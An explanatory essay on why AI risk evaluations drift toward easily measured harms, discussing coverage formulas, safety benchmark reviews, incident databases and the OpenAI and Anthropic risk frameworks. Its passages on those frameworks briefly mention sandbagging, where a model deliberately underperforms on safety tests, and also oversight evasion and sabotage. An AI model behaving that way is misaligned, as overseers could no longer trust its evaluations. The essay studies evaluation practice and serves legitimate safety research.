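# Why AI risk evaluations drift toward the harms that are easiest to measure

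## What a risk evaluation is and how its scope is set

A risk evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is an organised attempt to find out what harm the model could do, usually before its developer releases it. Evaluators can answer some questions quickly. To learn whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, they send it a batch of them and count the refusals, which takes an afternoon once the prompts exist. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests on a set of prompts meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

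An evaluation that takes an afternoon can't show whether a year of daily use weakens people's judgement. The best experiments so far cover a much shorter time. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised trials with 1,222 people, in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. In one trial, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, some of them with an AI assistant in a sidebar, and then did three more after the assistant was removed without warning. Those who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who had not. But the researchers had excluded anyone who failed most of the early problems, and participants with the assistant could avoid exclusion by asking it for answers, even if they couldn't do fractions. When the researchers repeated the trial with a pretest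 and nearly twice as many people, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. All this work gave only a modest answer about the effects of short-term use, and Liu and colleagues leave open what prolonged use does.

There is little longer-term evidence. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose early on but whose expertise gradually eroded. Surveys also link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cautions that a survey taken at one point in time cannot show that anyone's skills declined. The link could also arise because people who think less critically use AI more.

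Evaluators may test what they can score and leave slower harms unexamined because they can't score them, not because those harms matter less.

### From a harm to a score

A risk evaluation scores a model to assess a harm to people. Evaluators get from the harm to the score in several steps, and they make choices at each one. They name the concept they think captures the harm, choose an indicator (an observable quantity that stands in for the harm), build a test that measures the indicator, and reduce the results to a score. Operationalising a concept means turning it into something an evaluator can observe and score.

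Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the example of measuring how much text a chatbot produces that demeans social groups. The evaluators first have to pick the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Next they need to define "demeaning" in terms of patterns they can observe in the text, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs is the indicator, and adding up the counts gives a score. The evaluators also have to choose who does the counting. Sociolinguists know the patterns and members of the groups know the experience, but crowdworkers are likely to cost the least.

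Much of the concept's meaning is lost in this process. The score doesn't change if the chatbot demeans a group that is not on the list, or if it demeans a listed group with an ordinary slur and the chosen patterns don't include slurs. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can measure an abstract concept without leaving out some of its meanings. But Wallach and colleagues note that evaluators often revise the definition once they see what is feasible and what it costs. Convenience can therefore affect what evaluators say they are measuring, as well as which test they choose.

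OpenAI's test of emotional reliance, introduced in October 2025, follows the same steps. The harm is that a person comes to depend on a chatbot in an unhealthy way. The indicator is whether the chatbot's replies break OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence, as graded by a second AI model. This is reasonable to check, but the score could improve while users stay just as attached as before, because the test measures replies and not people.

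A benchmark is a fixed test that evaluators run on many models to compare them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) calls the structure of a safety benchmark a "proxy-of-a-proxy", because a set of prompts stands in for the harm and a number stands in for the model's responses. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users' exposure to harm has not necessarily halved, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to what they experience.

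Yu and colleagues suggest a partial repair for refusal scores, which is to weight them by how often people really make each kind of request:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

One test of the formula used Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones, but hateful requests were almost three times as common in logs of real conversations. From these two rates, the formula estimates an unsafe reply about self-harm in roughly one query in 90,000 and a hateful reply in roughly one in 15,000. The estimates differ sixfold even though the refusal rates are similar, and they still leave out how bad each reply would be.

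### What goes into scope

The scope of an evaluation is the set of harms, people, places and time spans it is meant to examine. Evaluators choose that set in a step called scoping, before the rest of the evaluation begins. To scope a harm out is to decide not to examine it further.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain that to set the scope, evaluators need to say what the system is for, how people might foreseeably misuse it, where the system begins and ends, and whom it affects. The list of affected people can be long even for a product with one purpose. One engineering standard for self-driving cars includes taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates alongside drivers and pedestrians. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, other companies build it into products its developer never sees, and the list of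 affected people has no clear end. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list even the ways people could misuse their systems.

Coverage is the share of a stated list of harms for which an evaluation supplies evidence. An evaluator who lists ten harms and gathers evidence on nine has 90% coverage, and could raise it to 100% by deleting the remaining harm from the list. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the reader knows who wrote the list and how.

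Omissions in scoping matter more because later steps mostly don't catch them. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that a test built from a specification rarely reveals harms that the specification left out. Databases of real-world AI incidents could catch some of these harms, but their maintainers rely mostly on English-language news, so harms outside English-speaking countries are less likely to be recorded. Harms that evaluators don't look for remain part of the residual risk, which is the expected harm left after testing and the resulting fixes.

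People outside the companies learn about scope mostly from documents that developers publish. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which severe risks it tests for and which results require action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarised OpenAI's framework as covering biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The chipmaker NVIDIA's framework also covers persuasion and unlawful discrimination at scale, so developers differ in which severe risks they include.

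A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Its contents list includes weapons, cyberattacks, child safety, disordered eating, political bias and model welfare, but has no heading for the loss of skill or judgement among users. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself (first-party evaluation) and brought in outside groups for some others (third-party evaluation).

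Other fields have been setting scope for much longer. An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of a project's likely effects, often legally required before a government approves the project. For a new motorway, assessors first decide which effects to study, then estimate them. These might include effects on air, water and wildlife. Assessors also call the first step scoping, and they have argued for decades about what it leaves out.

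Assessors carry out a health impact assessment (HIA), either on its own or as part of an EIA, to study how a project or policy is likely to affect people's health. Asthma and road injuries would be obvious effects to study for the motorway. Assessors might or might not include lost sleep, or the isolation of people the road cuts off from their neighbours.

### Why some harms are hard to measure

Loss of skill is a diffuse harm, meaning one spread so thinly over many people or a long time that no single event shows it. Diffuse harms tend to be hard to measure, but a harm can be hard to measure in at least four ways.

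People may not agree on what an evaluation should measure. Nearly everyone thinks AI systems should respect human autonomy, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no consensus definition of autonomy for people dealing with AI. An evaluator can pick one definition and score systems against it, but anyone who holds a different definition can reasonably ignore the result.

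Some harms are defined clearly enough but haven't happened yet when evaluators do their work. The same report describes a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, where models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that static tests cannot capture harms that emerge through sustained interaction between people and AI. Better test prompts won't help much if a harm takes months of use to appear.

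A harm can also be absent from every individual conversation and emerge only across many users or systems. Interacting AI agents, for example, may start to herd, each making a choice because the others have, and an evaluator who tests one agent alone will never see this. Ziosi and colleagues find that most current assessments look at models in isolation. Environmental assessors call this general kind of harm a cumulative effect, meaning one that arises from many actions that may each look minor alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that methods to detect or measure possible society-wide effects on human autonomy are lacking. The lack of methods is not evidence that these effects exist, and the report describes them as highly speculative.

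The remaining problem is practical. The data exist, or could exist, but they are secret or expensive. For example, a realistic trial of how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon needs many suitable participants, takes a long time, and may itself be a security risk. Cheaper substitutes can give inconclusive results. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a manipulative influence campaign. The model scored in the range that Anthropic's policy associates with harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

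The distinction matters because the problems have different remedies. Money and access to company data would help a lot with the weapons question but very little with a dispute about what autonomy means. A developer that has to decide on a release next month cannot wait a year for follow-up results, however much money it has. A single harm can also have several of these problems at once, as loss of skill probably does.

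### A weak and a strong form of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that harms that are easy to measure get more tests than their importance warrants. The strong form adds that ease of measurement is the main cause of this skew, and that the skew grows over time. People tend to conflate the two, but settling each one requires different evidence.

Someone could refute the weak form by ranking harms by importance, without looking at the existing tests, and then finding that the tests follow the ranking. The weak form would also fail if developers were studying the hard harms adequately by other means, such as monitoring after release, because a count of tests would miss that work. Nobody knows how large the hard-to-measure harms are, which is much of the original complaint, so any ranking will rest partly on judgement. A mismatch between the tests and the rankings would still be decent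 evidence for the weak form if it were large and appeared under several different rankings.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that the AI industry and technical researchers have largely overlooked both deskilling and addiction to AI, and they offer five connected explanations. Two concern measurement: some threats are more tangible than others, and researchers favor easier problems. The other three are regulation, commercial incentives, and industry's hold over academic research. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that the list rests heavily on their own perception. Even taken at face value, it supports the claim that ease of measurement is one of several causes, but not that it is the main one.

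Incentives are the most serious rival to ease of measurement as an explanation for which harms get evaluated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. Those harms are very often hard to measure too, so when a developer neglects one of them, either explanation fits. Cases where the two explanations lead to different predictions are more informative. Developers test for help with biological weapons even though it is hard to measure realistically. Non-consensual intimate images appear far easier to recognise, yet safety frameworks give them less emphasis. Two examples don't refute the strong form of the measurement explanation, though enough similar cases would.

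Harms may also become easier to measure because they receive attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard observe that toxicity attracted interest early, and that researchers then put major effort into datasets and benchmarks for it. Toxicity is now easy to measure partly because of that attention. This could support the strong form, since testing a harm would make it easier to test and so lead to more testing. It could also undercut the strong form, if the original interest had nothing to do with measurement. Only the history of particular tests can show whether the attention or the ease of measurement came first.

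Applying the same list of harms to evaluations from successive years would test the strong form's claim about growth over time. That claim is false if the harms that are hard to measure keep or increase their share. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance, one of these harms, among six categories of test for users under 18. The scores measure how well the model follows OpenAI's standards for teenagers in deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns against reading them as estimates of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. If researchers recorded only the names of harms, this test would count as progress on a hard-to-measure harm and so as evidence against the claim. They therefore also have to record which indicator each test uses.

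## What reviews of AI safety tests have counted

Auditing the coverage of a set of tests requires a list of harms, a list of tests, and a decision about which tests supply evidence about which harms. The auditor should list the harms, and do any ranking by importance, before looking at the tests, because an auditor who starts from the tests will tend to write a list that fits them. Two people should then match tests to harms separately and compare their answers. The matching can be hard. For example, a history quiz could count as a test of whether a model makes things up, or only as a test of what it knows, and the main result of one large audit depends on that choice.

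### Two coverage formulas

The simpler formula counts a harm as covered if it has any test at all:

coverage = number of listed harms with at least one test ÷ number of listed harms

It treats all harms as equally important. An auditor who thinks some matter more can give each harm a weight:

weighted coverage = total weight of listed harms with at least one test ÷ total weight of all listed harms

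The weights can change the answer a great deal. Yu and colleagues took figures for four kinds of request from WildChat, a log of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. Sexual content made up 5.93% of queries, violence and extremism 0.79%, hate and toxicity 0.14%, and self-harm 0.05%. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on three of these and leaves one out. Coverage is 75% whichever one is missing. If the auditor uses the shares of queries as weights, the results look like this:

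| Kind of request left untested | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 75% | 99% |
| Hate and toxicity | 75% | 98% |
| Violence and extremism | 75% | 89% |
| Sexual content | 75% | 14% |

By this measure, dropping the self-harm tests makes almost no difference, which is absurd if one bad reply could contribute to a death. An auditor who decides that a self-harm request matters 100 times as much as any other would get 58% instead of 99%. The auditor has to choose the number 100, because no dataset can supply it. The simple formula also relies on a judgement, that every harm matters equally, which hardly anyone believes.

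Neither formula accounts for the quality of the evidence. A harm counts as tested whether the evaluator asked one multiple-choice question about it or ran a year-long trial. A useful audit therefore also reports the amount of evidence for each harm.

### The tests available by the end of 2023

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected more than 200 safety evaluations for *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), which makes their review a good baseline for later ones. They searched academic databases, the websites of policy organisations and developers' own technical documents for English-language work published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. They included only evaluations that someone had tried on a generative AI system, and sorted them into six areas of risk: representation and toxicity, misinformation, leaks of private or hazardous information,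 malicious use, human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

They found three gaps. First, few evaluations covered malicious use, human autonomy, or socioeconomic and environmental harm. There were 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity, but 23% of those measured bias by how occupations were associated with two genders. Second, most evaluations covered only text. Four covered audio and none covered video, although AI systems could already produce convincing speech and music. Third, most evaluations examined a model's outputs in isolation, and few examined people using the model or its effects on society. Evaluations of autonomy and socioeconomic harm were more likely to examine use or social effects, so although these areas had few tests, a larger share of those tests were of the more realistic kind.

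The simple coverage formula would not show any of this. Each of the six areas had some tests in text, so coverage was 100%. If an auditor instead counts each area separately for text, images, audio and video, there are 24 combinations. The six for video have no tests, so coverage is at most 75%.

Some of the narrowness came from reuse. Researchers built the benchmarks Winogender and Winobias to study how language models work out which person a pronoun refers to. Developers later used them as general tests of social bias, and other researchers applied the same approach to image models. A test about gender and jobs thus became a standard test of discrimination, although it leaves out age, religion, disability and much else. Rauh and colleagues observe that reuse is especially common when developers face tight deadlines. This fits the idea that convenience affects what gets tested, although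 here it affected which part of a harm developers measured when they were already paying attention to that harm.

### What 210 safety benchmarks look for

Yu and colleagues sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how well researchers already understood the risk. Of these, 170 (81%) test for a known risk with material fixed in advance, such as a standard set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). Another 33 search for new examples of a risk that researchers already anticipate. One of these, GPTFuzz, automatically varies prompts to find jailbreaks that work. Five deal with problems that machine learning researchers know well but seldom treat as safety problems, such as the drop in performance when a model is given data unlike its training data. Only two look for failures that nobody had predicted. One of them, LLMArena, has several models interact so that harmful behaviour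 can emerge.

The 81% is less damning than it looks because a benchmark is a fixed test, and most will naturally cover things their designers already knew about. A count that included open-ended probing by experts, or studies of users, might come out differently. The four classes describe how familiar a risk is, not which harm it involves, so a manipulation benchmark with a fixed set of prompts belongs in the same class as one for swearing. The counts therefore can't be used in either coverage formula. Yu and colleagues state that current prompts are "optimized for ease of measurement", but that is their interpretation, not something they counted.

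Yu and colleagues' counts of how benchmarks work are better evidence about measurement. The main or only result of 166 of the 210 benchmarks is a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and the designers of just 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. In 143, the model gets one message and gives one reply, which can't capture harm that builds over weeks, even if the benchmark is named after such a harm. The designers of only 72 specified which risks their benchmark covers and which it leaves out. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

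Their correction for how often people make each kind of request separates sexual content from violence and extremism even more sharply than it did self-harm from hate. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of test requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism, which look like similar results. The corrected rates are:

sexual content: (1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 = 0.0115, or about one query in 87

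violence and extremism: (1 − 0.848) × 0.0079 = 0.0012, or about one query in 830

(A summary table in the paper swaps the refusal rates and results of these two categories, but the appendix lists them correctly.) The estimates differ almost tenfold. The difference in refusal rates accounts for a factor of only 1.3, and the rest comes from how often people ask for each. The exact figures are unreliable because WildChat's users are not a representative sample, but a gap this wide would remain even if the figures were off by a fairly large amount.

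Yu and colleagues account for severity in a copyright example, where they estimate what a chatbot's failures might cost a platform with about 1,000 daily users. They multiply the number of queries a year by the share that are jailbreaks, the model's failure rate, the chance of legal action and the typical damages. At a failure rate of 0.6%, the estimated cost is roughly $10,000 a year. Nobody knows what share of jailbreaks concern copyright, so they counted all jailbreaks instead. They could make the estimate because 202 American court awards put a dollar value on the harm. No comparable record exists for lost skill or emotional dependence, so auditors who want to weight harms by severity will find it easiest for harms that are already easy to measure.

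Potential harm also depends on how many people use a model. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below a "good" standard in 12.5% of cases. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. They stress that the burden is meant for setting priorities and does not estimate how many teenagers come to harm.

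### Sorting 195,000 questions by the EU's list of risks

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, and a Code of Practice sets out what they should consider. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) took 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies from the code and examined which of them existing benchmarks test. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label 194,955 benchmark questions, allowing more than one label per question. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with human experts' labels. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

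On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions were about the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact) and 31.2% were about unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Five questions were about autonomy, 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 31 about cyberattacks.

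The two averages overlap because many questions carry both labels, and they give each benchmark equal weight whatever its size. Pooling all the questions lowers the shares to 54% and 19%. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, because Prandi and colleagues count a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. They acknowledge that this conflates not knowing an answer with making one up. An auditor who matched tests to harms more strictly would find far fewer tests of hallucination.

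The choice of benchmarks matters even more. There were six:

| Benchmark | What it contains | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 115,700 |
| BBQ | Questions that probe social bias | 58,492 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 |
| Big Bench Hard | Varied tasks that models found difficult | 6,511 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions written by experts | 2,500 |
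| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common falsehoods | 790 |

Only two of the six benchmarks, BBQ and TruthfulQA, were built to test for a particular harm. Prandi and colleagues chose five of the six from benchmarks in the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added Humanity's Last Exam to see whether a newer benchmark did better. According to the same documents, OpenAI and Anthropic used biosecurity tests from SecureBio, but the researchers left those out of the analysis, so it isn't surprising that they found almost nothing on biological weapons. Their result is good evidence that general-purpose benchmarks can't demonstrate compliance with the code, but much weaker evidence that developers ignore the risks in it.

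Tests in system cards and safety frameworks, including those for weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, fill at least part of the gap. Developers choose these tests by their own rules and run many of them in private. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that outside groups such as METR and Apollo also carry out confidential evaluations, but argue that work outside a standard public process can't show compliance. That is a fair point about accountability, but it doesn't settle whether anyone has tested for the risks. Rauh and colleagues left the same question open, writing that some harms may go unassessed, or that developers may assess them without reporting it. Measuring how much of the gap developers fill would require sorting the tests in system cards the way Prandi and colleagues sorted benchmark questions.

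### The denominator problem

A coverage figure depends on which harms are listed and on how many questions a harm needs to count as tested. Of Prandi and colleagues' 22 capabilities and tendencies, 17 had at least one question, so coverage is 77%. The 17 include autonomy, which had only five questions. If the minimum is 1,000 questions, only six qualify and coverage falls to 27%.

The number of questions is not a good measure of attention either. Prandi and colleagues grouped the 22 items under four broader risks and reported 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation. Nearly all of it came from questions labelled as hallucination or bias, which they counted as parts of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive. A reader who saw only the 88.2% would conclude that a harm known to be hard to test was the best tested of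 the four. Of the 844 questions they counted for loss of control, 813 were labelled as misalignment with human values and only 31 had other labels. Most of the 813 were philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

Reviews that check for different risks find different gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* found no questions about AI systems colluding or coming into conflict with each other in the benchmarks it examined. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which covers 40 benchmarks for systems that act on a user's behalf, counts nine on the safety of several agents working together. The two results are compatible because the reviews examined different benchmarks. The review of agent benchmarks also found none that test whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it summarises a long conversation to save space. It would have missed this gap if that failure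 had not been on its list.

How finely the list divides harms can matter as much as which harms are on it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked whether companies involved in 1,901 incidents in which AI systems had caused harm warned investors about that type of harm in filings with the US securities regulator. With harms divided into 24 types, 50% of the incidents had no matching warning, either beforehand or in the company's next filing. For the same incidents and filings, the figure was 42% with seven broader types and 26% when a warning about any AI harm counted as a match.

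More testing doesn't solve this problem. Automated attackers now find more failures than human testers do on several standard benchmarks, but *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* points out that they search only within the harms, attacks and settings already in the benchmark. Most standard benchmarks are in English and come from teams in a few countries. If an auditor listed each harm separately for each major language, coverage would probably drop sharply, and more testing in English would not raise it.

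### Comparing the tests with recorded incidents

Studying harms that have already happened partly avoids disputes over which harms to list. An ideal study would check, for each recorded incident, whether the developer had tested the system for that kind of harm before the incident happened. The closest studies so far compare incidents with something other than tests.

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) extracted 37,401 mentions of risk from model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Model cards are short documents that developers publish alongside their models. The researchers compared the mentions with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteer editors compile from media reports.

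| Kind of harm | Share of risks in model cards | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Malicious use stands out in the table. Most of the incidents in that category involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and Rao and colleagues suggest that developers overlook such harms because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. But the developers' column counts the risks they mention, which may differ from the risks they test for. About 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others, and the column includes them, so one widely copied paragraph can count thousands of times. Hugging Face also hosts the work of individuals as well as large companies,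 so the table is a poor guide to what the leading developers test.

Allmendinger and colleagues come closer to the ideal design, because they compared each incident with the filings in force when it began. Companies had already warned investors about the relevant type of harm in 62% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in 1% of incidents involving harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. When the researchers shuffled the types of harm among each company's incidents, the figures were 54% and 29%, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The share of all incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for harms to society it has barely changed, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

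These are warnings to investors, and a company has to give them only when a risk could matter financially. Incentives could therefore explain the pattern at least as well as measurement could. The sample also leaves out private companies, and OpenAI alone had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Still, a researcher could easily apply the same method to tests by replacing the filings with the system cards in force on the date of each incident.

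Testing a model may not be the right way to find some of these harms. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 reported incidents involving children by the failure most directly responsible. They attributed 196 (15%) to the model's behaviour or a technical fault, 779 (59%) to how companies and institutions had designed, deployed or governed the product, and most of the rest to misuse. One case involved a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. Jiao and colleagues note that harm can build up this way without any single reply crossing a safety threshold, so a benchmark that scores one reply at a time would miss it.

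Jiao and colleagues did not check which benchmarks the systems had passed, so they have not shown that the products were "safe by benchmark". Their two coders agreed only moderately about the type of failure, and they call those findings provisional.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a database of AI agent failures, each labeled with the mechanism behind it. Evaluators can use the records as starting points for test scenarios. They can then compare the labels with a set of tests to find mechanisms the tests leave out, a comparison that had been missing.

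Incident records are also seriously biased, because news reports favour sudden, visible events. Jiao and colleagues warn that dependence and subtle persuasion build up in private and rarely produce anything to report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats the number of incidents in a database as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. If an auditor used Rao and colleagues' incident shares as weights, overreliance and loss of human agency would together get 2% of the weight, and an evaluation that ignored both could still reach 98% weighted coverage. Auditors can reasonably add a harm to their list because incidents have been reported, but a lack of reports is a poor reason to remove one.

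## How developers and regulators choose which risks to test

The leading developers publish their rules for choosing which severe risks to test for, and OpenAI's stated reasons include ease of measurement. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure the risk. OpenAI was still using the framework to judge new models in September 2026.

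### OpenAI's five criteria

A capability has to create a risk that meets all five:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that "measure capabilities that closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- Severe: the harm could realistically reach the framework's threshold, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
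- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

Skill loss could meet some of OpenAI's criteria but would probably fail others. A harm spread across many people can be severe by this definition, since a loss of $500 for each of a billion people comes to $500 billion. The chain of causes is also easy to describe. But skill loss would probably fail on measurability, because a 15-minute trial doesn't closely track what happens over years of use. It would probably fail the last criterion too, because skills fade slowly and people can often relearn them. So even with a perfect test, skill loss might not make OpenAI's list.

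OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three capabilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It describes these as areas where the company has "mature evaluations". Each has a High threshold, at which OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release, and a Critical threshold, at which it must halt further development until it has specified stronger safeguards.

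OpenAI also keeps a list of research categories for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the criteria. Some need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others, such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, matter mainly because they could defeat OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI commits to studying these capabilities and developing tests for them, and some can trigger extra checks on a model that is already dangerous in another way. But they have no High or Critical thresholds of their own.

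Ease of testing matters again once a capability is on the main list. Every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests, whose scores stand in for the capability OpenAI cares about. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether to order slower work, such as laboratory studies and probing by outside experts. If the automated scores stay low, the group can recommend that OpenAI take no further action. OpenAI justifies this arrangement by pointing to how often it now releases models. But if a test wrongly gives a low score, the group may not order the study that would expose the mistake. OpenAI plans to check the automated tests with periodic deeper studies, which should catch some of these errors.

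Severity also affects the choice of tests. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because it expects biological attacks to be worse, and it uses the biological results to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold for both.

### What happened to nuclear weapons and persuasion

In the 2025 revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the research categories. Much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, and OpenAI wrote that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI can't solve this measurement problem alone. But it also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in a bomb). Those barriers affect whether a model's help would make much difference, and they would remain even if OpenAI had perfect tests.

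OpenAI wrote that nuclear risks were likely to be of "substantially greater severity", but in context it appears to be comparing them with radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The remark explains why OpenAI would research nuclear risks first, but doesn't show that it considered them the worst risk of all. Still, a nuclear attack would easily meet the threshold of thousands of deaths, so OpenAI stopped tracking a very severe risk at least partly because it could not study it properly.

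OpenAI continues to test whether its models refuse high-risk requests about building weapons. Refusals are much easier to measure than capability, but they are weak evidence of how much a model could help someone who got around them.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criterion they failed. It could have been any of several. It would be hard to trace thousands of deaths to a persuasion campaign, propaganda is much older than AI, and changes of opinion are usually neither instant nor permanent. A campaign's effect on an election is also very difficult to measure.

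Difficulty of measurement does not seem to be the only reason OpenAI excluded persuasion, since the framework's research categories would have been the natural place for a risk that was only hard to measure. The sentence that excludes persuasion also refers to the definition of severe harm, so OpenAI may have thought persuasion was not severe enough, though only OpenAI could confirm this.

OpenAI now deals with persuasion through rules on how its models should behave, bans on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that this includes monitoring how people use the models after release. OpenAI had previously said that it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Persuasion was then one of the risk categories it tracked, so a high score on it could in principle have stopped a release.

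### The case for requiring measurability

A threshold can bind a company only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. Suppose a developer promised never to release a model that "gravely weakens public debate". Before each launch, its staff would have to argue about whether the promise applied, and those who wanted to launch could nearly always interpret it in a way that allowed them to. A test agreed in advance makes that harder and lets outsiders check the decision.

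A measurable threshold can lead a developer to restrict and pause its own work, as OpenAI's handling of Astra shows. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to work on the model, much of which stayed paused while staff moved it to more secure systems. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

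The threshold was only one cause of the slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the slowdown both to the evidence about Astra and to a recent security incident involving Hugging Face. It also promises to revise the Preparedness Framework. But these steps were expensive, and the people arguing for them would have had much less to point to if the threshold had been vaguer.

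This is a good argument against setting thresholds that nobody can check, but a weaker one for leaving a risk out, because a developer can take on other duties instead. For example, Anthropic (2026) explained in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It kept the risk in scope and committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

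Later that month Anthropic rewrote its whole policy along similar lines. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that a developer whose model reaches a threshold "make a strong argument" that the risk is low, because Anthropic can't yet specify which evaluations will settle the question. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. It also says it can't commit to following all of these industry-wide recommendations on its own.

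Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months that includes its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. These reports are a good starting point for judging the scope of its evaluations. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that risk from misaligned models is low, and part of that argument is a separate claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. Readers can at least dispute that claim, whereas they could easily overlook a harm that is missing from a list of tests.

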